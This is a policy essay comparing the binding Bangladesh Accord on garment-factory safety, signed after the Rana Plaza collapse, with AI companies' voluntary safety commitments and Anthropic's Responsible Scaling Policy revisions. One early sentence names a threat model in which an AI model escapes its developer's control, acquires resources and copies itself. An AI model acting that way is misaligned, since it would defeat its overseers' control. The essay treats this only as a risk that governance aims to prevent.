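# Binding industry accords after disasters, and what they imply for enforceable AI safety commitments

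## What AI companies have promised and what "binding" would add

It is an open question whether competing AI companies can bind themselves to common safety rules, and whether it would take a disaster to make them do it. Other industries have faced the same question, with mixed results. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, rival clothing brands had signed a contract with trade unions that let the unions take a brand to arbitration, a private hearing whose decision the parties agree in advance to accept and courts will enforce. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands, chemical companies wrote a code of conduct that gave outsiders no such right. AI companies' commitments so far are closer to the chemical companies' code.

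An accord is a single agreement that several companies sign, sometimes along with unions or other bodies, and each party that signs is a signatory. An accord, or a promise that one company makes alone, is binding when someone other than the company can enforce it through a court, an arbitrator or a regulator. The clothing brands signed their binding accord voluntarily, so a voluntary commitment can still be binding.

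Frontier AI companies, most prominently OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety commitments are public promises about how they will test, secure, release or withhold those models. The most serious promises concern rare but very large harms. A model might give someone with modest scientific training enough help to make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. It might also escape its developer's control, acquire resources and copy itself. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, which they consider consistent with California's AI safety law.

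### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The first set of promises came out of the White House in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. The other four commitments, which concerned public trust, were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research risks to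 society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scope was narrower than that list suggests. The July text covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. The signatories also intended to keep the promises only until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

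In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories outside the United States included Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai in China. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House commitments in one respect. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk under the threshold. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

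The strongest promise in either document is to hold a model back, but it leaves nearly every decision to the company. Each signatory sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its own model has reached them. It may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. It may withhold sensitive commercial information, and it must explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

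A safety framework is a document in which a company names the model capabilities it considers dangerous and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Anthropic promised that if a model could do a certain dangerous thing, it would put matching safeguards in place before going further. It grouped the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels and activated the third in May 2025, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models would give little help to novices seeking chemical or biological weapons. The new safeguards included filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security around the model's weights.

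### How well the companies kept them

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check on the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. They then searched for evidence that each of the 16 companies had done what each excerpt described, making 480 judgments in total. They counted only documents that the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

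The average score was 53%, with a range from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and early signatories tended to do better than later ones. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. A company may guard its weights well but, for sound security reasons, not disclose how, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some signatories also largely do not develop models, so they had few weights of their own to guard. The low marks are therefore weak evidence of poor security, but much better evidence that, 17 months after the first companies signed, nobody outside the companies could tell who had kept which promise. High marks do not necessarily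 show that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since it may have been doing the same things before it signed.

Part of the trouble was vague drafting. Two of the indicators are whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children, and fair-minded people could disagree about either when judging the same company. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion and fit the kind of company making them, and that signatories report publicly on what they did, for instance six months after signing.

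The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signatory had to produce a document by a set date. Williams and Freund (2026) counted 12 companies with a framework of this kind in March 2026, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Even if all 12 were among the original 16 signatories, at least four of the 16 had published nothing comparable a year after the deadline. The shortfall is larger across the full list, because more organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments carry no penalty for missing the deadline.

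At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic listed the ways it had not followed the policy exactly. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model could do. Anthropic judged that these small lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It may well have been right that the shorter interval led to rushed tests, but the company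 that broke the rule also judged the breach and rewrote the rule.

### How a company can withdraw a promise

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. The original version had an escape clause that applied only in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version broadened the clause so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause altogether.

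Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were already out. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, the safeguards that the policy implied for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated an executive's remark to TIME that it made no sense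 to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old rules had begun to distort Anthropic's judgment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure. He wrote that nobody had designed the policy to produce a voluntary pause, though he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. He did not expect any frontier AI company to pause or slow significantly because of such a document.

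Critics still thought the pledge had been worth something. Williams and Freund argue that it made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible alarm. They expect less reaction to a report in which the company concludes that the risk is unacceptably high and then explains why it is going ahead. They also worry that companies which had copied the old policy will copy the retreat without adopting the new reporting duties that came with it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing AI that they themselves assessed as highly dangerous. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME that Anthropic was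 moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models, as reported in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

Williams and Freund nonetheless came to support the change because they thought an honest policy was better than a pledge the company would not honour. That seems right, but it concedes that the pledge would not have held. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons by pushing many busy teams in the same direction. Fear of embarrassment was enough to secure safeguards the company could manage, but not to preserve a promise that might have required it to stop training models while competitors continued.

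In place of the pledge, Anthropic adopted two new practices. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are public targets, not hard commitments, and it issues Risk Reports on its models every three to six months. Such goals can work. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an internal method of defeating its own safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. Anthropic itself ran the comparison and decided that the goal had been met.

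On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic said that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay to training. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the news in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for legislation, refers to the 2026 White House accord, and describes the company's own steps as voluntary and unilateral, with the hope of formalising them over time. Until that happens, Anthropic can end the pause at its own discretion.

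### Four requirements for a binding commitment

A commitment has to meet four requirements before anyone can hold a company to it.

1. Specific obligations: the text sets out what the company must do, and by when, precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether it has complied.
2. Independent inspection: people whom the inspected company does not choose, direct or pay on its own check what it has done.
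3. An outsider entitled to complain: a union, a customer, a regulator or another signatory has the right to start proceedings over a breach.
4. A forum whose decision courts enforce: a court, or an arbitrator whose award a court will uphold, decides the complaint and can order a remedy.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes a similar standard from the political theorist Mark Bovens, under which a body is accountable only if others can observe its conduct, require it to justify that conduct before a competent forum, and impose consequences. The four requirements divide accountability a little more finely because industrial agreements tend to fail at particular points. An inspector's report is of little use if nobody may act on it, and a right to arbitration is of little use if the arbitrator has to apply a term as vague as whether a company has "empowered" its staff.

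Enforcement would address only some of Anthropic's reasons for its retreat. If the companies that matter all signed, none of them would be pausing alone. Karnofsky doubts that this describes the present situation, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so those companies would have to sign too. The difficulty of measuring thresholds is harder to solve, because no arbitrator can enforce a threshold that nobody can locate. Enforcement would also increase the pressure on a company to find that its models fall short of the threshold, which is a strong reason to have somebody else do the measuring. Karnofsky's general warning that a rigid promise drafted in ignorance can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety would still apply, and the mistake would be more serious if the promise were harder to escape.

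Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a fair commitment to test against the four requirements because it is far more detailed than the White House or Seoul texts. It took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

Some of the policy's obligations are specific. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication, and must share the full text with at least 200 employees. If it decides that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or runaway automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. An arbitrator could rule on these deadlines from the dates alone. The duties that concern safety itself are looser. Anthropic may depart from a safeguard described in a Risk Report as long as it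 tracks and reports the change. The board can amend the whole policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its mission, and need only publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued four revisions between April and July 2026.

Inspection exists in a partial form. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its public version omits information important to judging the risk. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold, although the Trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative. The reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete text, and they may publish their disagreements. These are real protections, but Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval,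 and they review chiefly the company's own account of its models. A third party also checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. This falls short of the definition of independent inspection, though the Trust's veto over reviewers brings it closer than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments.

Anthropic's policy has few provisions for complaints and enforcement. Employees may report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The policy gives no customer, government, union or competitor a right to bring a complaint. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decides what the policy means and, together with the chief executive, whether a risk assessment is good enough. The policy does not provide for an arbitrator or a court. Since January 2026, California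 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic addresses that duty in a separate document.

One promise in Anthropic's policy already depends on what its competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment, if necessary, until its precautions match theirs, but only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparably advanced model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know this. Inspectors with the same access to every company could find out.

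## How the Rana Plaza collapse led to a binding agreement

H&M, the Swedish chain that buys more clothes from Bangladesh than any other company, announced on 13 May 2013 that it would sign the Bangladesh Accord. It had rejected a very similar plan at a meeting in 2011, and it still refused to sign in December 2012, weeks after a factory fire killed 112 people. The collapse of Rana Plaza on 24 April 2013 clearly contributed to the change. But Bangladesh had already suffered a string of deadly factory disasters, and only two companies had signed anything binding before the collapse.

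### Earlier disasters and the audits that missed them

The disaster most like Rana Plaza had happened eight years earlier in Savar, the same industrial suburb of Dhaka. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 11 April 2005, the Spectrum sweater factory, a nine-storey building on a former swamp, collapsed during the night shift and killed 64 people. A worker had seen cracks in a wall five days before. When he reported them, he was told to keep his mouth shut and work, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Spectrum* (2006).

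Four days after the collapse, Clean Clothes Campaign (2005), a network of trade unions and labour rights groups, named six European companies whose clothes came from the factory, including Carrefour and Zara's owner, Inditex. It also called for an independent international committee of engineers and safety experts to examine the industry over several years, but no such committee followed. The buyers discussed a voluntary relief fund for the victims, at an estimated cost of €1.2 million, but a year later only three of them had pledged to contribute without conditions.

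More disasters followed in the next few years. A fire at KTS Textile Industries in Chittagong killed 63 people in February 2006. Another killed 21 at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka in February 2010. That December, 29 workers died in a fire at That's It Sportswear, where locked exits trapped them on the upper floors. The factory's customers included Gap, JC Penney, Target and PVH, the American owner of Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein.

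Most of the big brands already checked their suppliers through social audits, in which their own staff or a commercial firm visited a factory and compared it with a code of conduct. These audits had a poor record. *Gap, Abercrombie, and JCPenney Lag Behind on Factory Safety Initiatives* (International Labor Rights Forum and Worker Rights Consortium, 2012) reports that H&M's inspectors visited the Garib & Garib factory after a fire in August 2009 and found nothing remarkable, and that the factory held a certificate from an industry scheme. Auditors also certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, Pakistan, a few weeks before a fire there in September 2012 killed 289 workers, by the count at the time.

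Campaigners with a case to make supplied much of this evidence, but the companies conceded an important part of it. After Rana Plaza, several said their routine inspections could not check whether a building was structurally sound, according to Reuters' *Gap looks for changes to how disputes resolved in courts*. Two of the factories inside Rana Plaza had passed an audit against the code of a European industry body, which later explained that its code covered labour issues, not building standards.

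The brands also kept their audit results private, so a company that found a danger could quietly move its orders elsewhere while its competitors went on buying. Some of Garib & Garib's customers said they had done this before the 2010 fire, according to Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Somebody had to publish the results and the buyers had to act on them together, because better auditors alone would not have solved this problem.

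### The 2012 agreement that too few companies signed

Unions began drafting safety proposals after the Garib & Garib fire. In April 2010 four labour rights groups turned these proposals into a list of demands for buyers, and a year later the unions presented a draft contract to about a dozen large retailers in Dhaka. The contract would have required each company to publish the fire hazards it found, pay factories more so that they could make repairs, contribute at least $500,000 over two years and accept legal liability. On the second day of the meeting, Walmart's director of ethical sourcing said that the necessary investment was "not financially feasible". No company agreed to the contract, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Major retailers failed to agree on fire safety* (2012), which drew on the minutes and accounts from people who attended.

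The unions and labour groups kept negotiating separately with Gap and PVH, and PVH signed a two-year agreement on 15 March 2012. It provided for a chief inspector independent of the brands, published inspection results, compulsory repairs, union access to factories for safety training and a complaints system for workers. Brands had to pay prices high enough for factories to afford the repairs, and they had to keep ordering from factories that were improving. *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (Alford, 2013) describes a nine-member committee to run the programme, with four members from labour, four from the companies and one chosen by the other eight. No company would pay more than $500,000 a year towards inspections, and disputes would go to binding arbitration.

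PVH had more reason than most companies to settle. Its talks with the labour groups had stalled, and in February the groups took the story to ABC News. PVH announced the agreement on 21 March, just before the network broadcast a report on the deaths at That's It Sportswear, according to The World's *Tommy Hilfiger caves on factory labor conditions ahead of ABC report* (2012).

The agreement would take effect only when four major buyers had signed. Such a threshold sensibly protects the first company to sign, which would otherwise pay for a programme that its competitors could ignore, but it also means that one company's refusal can delay everyone. The German retailer Tchibo became the second signatory in September 2012, and Gap, which had helped write the text, would have been the third.

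Gap withdrew on 2 October and announced its own programme instead. It would appoint a chief fire safety inspector, give suppliers access to up to $20 million in capital for repairs, and provide up to $2 million towards the wages of workers who lost shifts during the work. Gap Inc. (2012) called the inspector independent and promised to share the results with governments and the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards. But Gap would choose the inspector, no union had a part in the programme, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. Associated Press' *Big brands rejected Bangladesh factory safety plan* reports that a Gap spokesperson later said the company had refused the unions' version because it did not want to expose itself to lawsuits or pay factories more for safety upgrades.

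On 24 November 2012, seven weeks after Gap withdrew, fire destroyed the nine-storey Tazreen Fashions factory in Dhaka and killed 112 people. Walmart was among the companies whose garments were found in the ruins. The campaigners now had a finished text and two signatories, and within days they were pressing the American and European governments to bring other brands in. No other company signed. H&M's manager for sustainability said that the factories and the Bangladeshi government should take responsibility. In December Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros, a Swiss retailer, proposed a looser agreement through an industry body, with GIZ, the German government's development agency, as coordinator. It partly overlapped with the campaigners' text but had no binding way to settle disputes.

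The unions responded to the companies' proposal by offering to look for a way to merge the two plans, and the parties arranged to meet on 29 April 2013. Rana Plaza collapsed five days before the meeting.

### Three weeks in April and May 2013

Rana Plaza was an eight-storey building that housed five garment factories, and its owners had added the upper floors illegally. On 23 April cracks appeared in the concrete columns and an official ordered the building to close, but the factories' managers called workers in the next morning and threatened to withhold overtime pay. The power failed at about half past eight, generators on the roof started up, and their vibration brought down a corner column and then the whole building. Dunning's *The Bangladesh Accord* gives a death toll of at least 1,134. About 2,500 people were hurt.

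Rescuers searched the ruins until 13 May, so the reported death toll kept rising while the brands and unions negotiated. The meeting of 29 April appointed a committee to write a joint text by 5 May, but the two sides soon found they could not agree on the main principles. On 5 May two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, published their own text, which closely followed the 2012 agreement, and gave the brands until midnight on 15 May to sign.

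The unions had accepted several of the companies' requests, but the agreement still included binding arbitration. The programme would last five years instead of two, and in return a brand that dropped an unsafe factory no longer had to move its orders to another one in Bangladesh. Brands could pay for repairs through loans, joint investments or direct payments as well as through higher prices. The labour rights groups, which had been full parties in 2012, signed only as witnesses.

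On 13 May, H&M, Inditex, C&A, Primark and Tesco joined PVH and Tchibo in committing to the accord, bringing the total to seven companies. By the next day, the accord covered more than 1,000 factories, according to IndustriALL's *Final Countdown for companies to sign Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013). Benetton joined on 14 May, after activists criticized it because its clothes had been found in the ruins. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety released* (2013) reported that at least 24 companies had joined before the midnight deadline, and UN News' *UN human rights chief welcomes signing of Bangladesh work safety accord* (2013) reported 37 at the deadline. More than 40 companies took part in the formal signing on 23 May. The total reached 67 by 4 July and, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, 220 by July 2015.

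### Why the American retailers formed the Alliance

Most large American retailers did not join. Gap said in mid-May that it was ready to sign that day if the unions changed how disputes would be resolved, and it described itself as "six sentences away". IndustriALL replied that nobody could amend the text.

Gap's chief executive, Glenn Murphy, told shareholders that the company could face unlimited liability. In FDRA's *Legal Experts Debate U.S. Retailers' Risks of Signing Bangladesh Accord*, a legal adviser to the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade body, said that after another fire, victims' families might use a brand's promises in the accord as grounds for suing it in the United States. American courts, unlike European courts generally, let large groups sue together and lawyers work for a share of the winnings, and they do not usually make a losing plaintiff pay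 the other side's costs. The fear had some precedent, since Gap, Walmart and 22 other retailers had paid $20 million in 2003 to settle claims over garment workers on the Pacific island of Saipan.

There were good replies to this argument. John Coffee, a corporate law professor at Columbia University, pointed out that the Supreme Court had just made it much harder for foreign workers to sue in American courts over events abroad. Scott Nova of the Worker Rights Consortium, which had helped to draft the 2012 agreement, challenged Gap to find the words in the accord that created the liability, and called the argument a ruse in Inter Press Service's *U.S. Retailers Holding Out on Bangladesh Safety Agreement* (2013). American law probably made signing riskier, but it did not prevent companies from signing. PVH faced the same courts and signed, and two other American companies had joined it by the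 end of May.

Liability was one of several objections. Some workplace experts expected repairs to cost an average of at least $500,000 per factory, which could total more than $1 billion nationwide, and the accord did not say how brands and factory owners would split the bill. Walmart said that the accord's rules on governance and disputes dealt with matters that belonged to retailers, suppliers and governments. The National Retail Federation's president complained of an agenda "driven by special interests", by which he meant the unions. IndustriALL's general secretary thought that European retailers were more receptive because they were used to bargaining with unions. All of these were reasons not to sign, so the companies' public statements are not enough to determine which mattered most. The best evidence that enforcement was Gap's main difficulty by May is that it asked to change only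 one clause, the one on disputes.

On 30 May the American companies announced separate talks at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, co-chaired by former senators George Mitchell and Olympia Snowe. Inter Press Service's *Walmart, Gap Seek Separate Safety Standards for Bangladesh Factories* (2013) noted that no workers' organisation took part. On 10 July, 17 North American retailers launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance was also a contract, but it did not provide for arbitration. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's comparison of the two plans, Walmart explained at the launch that workers could report breaches to the companies, which would then act. Worker Rights Consortium's *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart Gap Plan a Sham* (2023) objected that the plan did not mention a right to refuse dangerous work, which might have saved the people whose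 managers ordered them back into Rana Plaza. The Alliance's members saw "two strong plans with a common goal", in a statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2013) republished.

The Alliance also helps to explain the accord. Retailers on both sides of the Atlantic responded to the collapse with joint safety programmes. Unions wrote the accord and could enforce it, but they could not enforce the Alliance's programme, which retailers wrote for themselves. It therefore seems that the collapse made companies willing to act together, and that the accord was binding because unions wrote it. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies that most disliked enforcement were also the ones that chose to write their own plan.

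### Comparing Rana Plaza with the disasters before it

Several conditions present in May 2013 had also been present after earlier disasters.

| Disaster | Deaths | Western buyers identified | Agreement ready to sign | Earlier signatories | What the buyers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum, April 2005 | 64 | Yes, within four days | No | None | Discussed a voluntary relief fund |
| That's It Sportswear, December 2010 | 29 | Yes | No, only a list of demands | None | Held talks; PVH signed after 15 months |
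| Tazreen, November 2012 | 112 | Yes | Yes | Two | Proposed a looser plan; nobody signed |
| Rana Plaza, April 2013 | 1,134 | Yes, on the same day | Yes | Two | 37 companies signed within three weeks |

Brand labels in the rubble cannot have been enough to produce a binding agreement, since buyers had faced the same embarrassment after Spectrum and Tazreen. Labels also did not determine which companies signed after Rana Plaza. JC Penney had a connection to the building and joined the Alliance, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *A history of negligence*. Gap, which bought from almost 80 Bangladeshi factories but had no link to Rana Plaza, also joined the Alliance. Labels may still have influenced particular companies, most likely Benetton.

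Organised campaigners had also been at work since 2005, so their presence does not explain the timing. They were present for every disaster in the table, so the table cannot show whether the accord could have happened without them. Other evidence suggests that they mattered a good deal. They got PVH to sign by threatening it with television coverage, without a new catastrophe on the scale of Rana Plaza, and they and the unions wrote most of the text.

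The Tazreen fire shows that a ready text was not enough to produce the accord, even with two companies already committed to it. But the accord probably could not have come so quickly without one. PVH had taken almost a year to sign after the unions first presented their draft in Dhaka, and Gap had negotiated for more than a year without signing. In 2013 the joint drafting committee failed within a week. The unions could set a deadline of 15 May only because they had an older agreement to fall back on.

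H&M's signature differed from PVH's and Tchibo's because of the company's size. Dunning, who later arbitrated disputes under the accord, treats H&M's signing as the tipping point and thinks companies accepted the cost partly because their competitors did too. That is plausible, but four other large buyers committed on the same day, and all of them faced the same deadline. The dates do not show whether H&M led the others or merely announced first.

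The remaining explanation is scale. Tazreen and Rana Plaza are the closest comparison available because they happened five months apart in the same city's garment industry, with the same campaigners, much the same text and the same two signatories. Rana Plaza killed ten times as many people. The Karachi fire killed more than twice as many people as Tazreen and had not led to a rush to sign either, but it happened in Pakistan and the agreement covered only Bangladesh.

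But several things besides the number of deaths had changed since Tazreen. The search for bodies kept the story in the news for almost three weeks, and a petition to the brands passed a million signatures. The unions had set a deadline and made concessions, and a meeting of the relevant people was already scheduled. The brands had also had five months to show that their own response to Tazreen would work, and another disaster had followed. Because these changes came together and produced a single agreement, nobody can say how much each contributed, or whether a collapse that killed 300 people would have been enough.

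H&M's explanations suggest why the collapse persuaded some companies and not others. In December 2012 H&M objected that safety was the job of factory owners and the government. In May 2013 its manager for social sustainability, Anna Gedda, said that the accord's legal force "was not a big issue" for the company. The collapse killed more than a thousand people in a building that an official had ordered closed, which was a powerful argument against leaving safety to the factories and the state. But it did not reduce the fear of American lawsuits, which was Gap's objection both before and after the collapse.

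## How the Bangladesh Accord could be enforced against companies

H&M and its competitors signed the Bangladesh Accord in May 2013. A garment worker normally has a contract with the factory owner, and the owner has one with the brand or its agent, but no contract connects the worker with the brand. Salminen (2018), in *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, argues that the accord differed structurally from earlier corporate schemes mainly because it was an enforceable contract between the buyers and people who represented the workers.

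IndustriALL, UNI and eight Bangladeshi unions signed for labour, according to the International Accord. Brands signed as the other party. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government did not sign, so if a factory had cracked columns, the unions could not bring a claim against its owner, only against a brand that bought from the factory and had not done what it promised about the cracks.

### What each company had to do

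The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a five-year programme and sorted each company's suppliers into three tiers, so a company could not comply by putting forward a few model factories. Tier 1 factories had to make up at least 30% or so of what the company bought in Bangladesh, by volume, and were subject to inspections, compulsory repairs and fire safety training. Tiers 1 and 2 together had to make up about 65%, and Tier 2 factories had the same duties except for the training. The remaining factories, mostly those with occasional orders, had an initial inspection for serious dangers, and any found to be high-risk were treated as Tier 2.

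A steering committee ran the programme. The companies and the unions chose up to three members each, and the International Labour Organization supplied a neutral chair. The committee hired the chief inspector but could not interfere with the inspector's visits or reports without clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence.

Article 12 set out the central obligation: when an inspector found a fault, every signatory that used the factory had to require the owner to repair it on a mandatory timetable. If the owner would not cooperate, Article 21 obliged the company to issue warnings and, in the end, to stop buying. Brands did not own the factories, so the accord relied on their power to withhold orders. It could be disputed whether a brand had broken its promise if it pressed a factory hard and the factory still missed its deadline. The brand could argue that its only duty was to demand the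 repair, and the unions could reply that a mandatory timetable required more than repeated warnings.

The threat of losing orders does not help a factory owner who cannot afford a sprinkler system. Article 22 therefore required companies to make it "financially feasible" for Tier 1 and Tier 2 factories to carry out repairs and stay safe, whether through prices or other support. It set no formula or upper limit. Of the four requirements for a binding commitment, the article was weakest on the first, specific obligations. A repair deadline is easy to check, but judging whether a price was high enough requires the factory's accounts.

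Article 23 committed companies to keep their orders from these factories at or above the previous year's level for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable. Each company also paid a share of the programme's running costs in proportion to the volume it bought, up to $500,000 a year. *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord* (Croucher, Houssart and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programme spent about $11 million a year, which is roughly $50,000 for each of some 200 brands. Unlike these commitments, the obligation on repairs was open-ended.

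### An American precedent

Unions in the United States had made clothing buyers answerable for their contractors decades before the Accord. Companies called jobbers marketed clothes but paid independent contractors to make them. *Lead Firms, Joint Liability and the Regulation of Work* (2014) explains that the contractors' unionised workers bargained directly with the jobbers for contracts called jobbers' agreements.

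In *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains*, Anner, Bair and Blasi (2012) credit these agreements with dramatically improving American garment workers' wages and conditions for much of the twentieth century. The International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union used them to make jobbers pay contractors a fair price, to limit how freely jobbers could switch contractors, and to make jobbers directly liable for some of the contractors' labour costs. Underpaid contractors tend to pass the shortfall on to their workers, so the union targeted the companies that set the price.

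Anner and colleagues think the same pressure explains poor conditions in today's exporting countries. They calculated that the real price of clothing imported into the United States fell by 48% per square metre between 1989 and 2010. Over the same period, the average workers' rights score of the 20 largest exporters fell from 1.33 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. These declines fit their argument but don't prove that low prices caused the loss of rights, because much else changed in those years, including the end of import quotas and China's rise as a supplier.

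Articles 22 and 23 of the Bangladesh Accord applied the first two of the jobbers' obligations in a weaker form. Brands had to pay factories enough to make their buildings safe, but did not have to pay enough for decent wages. They also had to keep ordering for two years, though the conditions left them some room to stop. The third obligation had no real counterpart, because brands were not liable for a factory's unpaid wages. Even when repairs closed a building and the accord required workers to keep their income for up to six months, the factory had to pay them and the brand only had to insist that it did.

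### From a complaint to a court order

If the unions believed that a Swedish retailer was ignoring missed repair deadlines, they would first file a petition with the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. If the retailer ignored that decision, the unions could ask a Swedish court to enforce it. Only the parties to the accord could use this procedure. A worker could report a danger confidentially to the chief inspector but could not start a case against a brand.

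The last step, enforcing an award in court, relied on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitral awards that more than 170 states have joined. Courts in member states must generally enforce awards made in other member states without reconsidering who was right. They can refuse only on limited grounds, for instance if the losing side had no proper chance to present its case, the arbitrators decided something the parties had not submitted to them, or enforcement would violate the country's basic public policy. As Croucher and colleagues point out, the unions could also seek enforcement in any other member state, which matters if a company keeps its assets abroad. No treaty of comparable reach covers the judgments of ordinary courts. Arbitration was therefore probably the most dependable way for union federations based in Switzerland to obtain an order that a court would enforce against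 a foreign retailer over factories in Dhaka.

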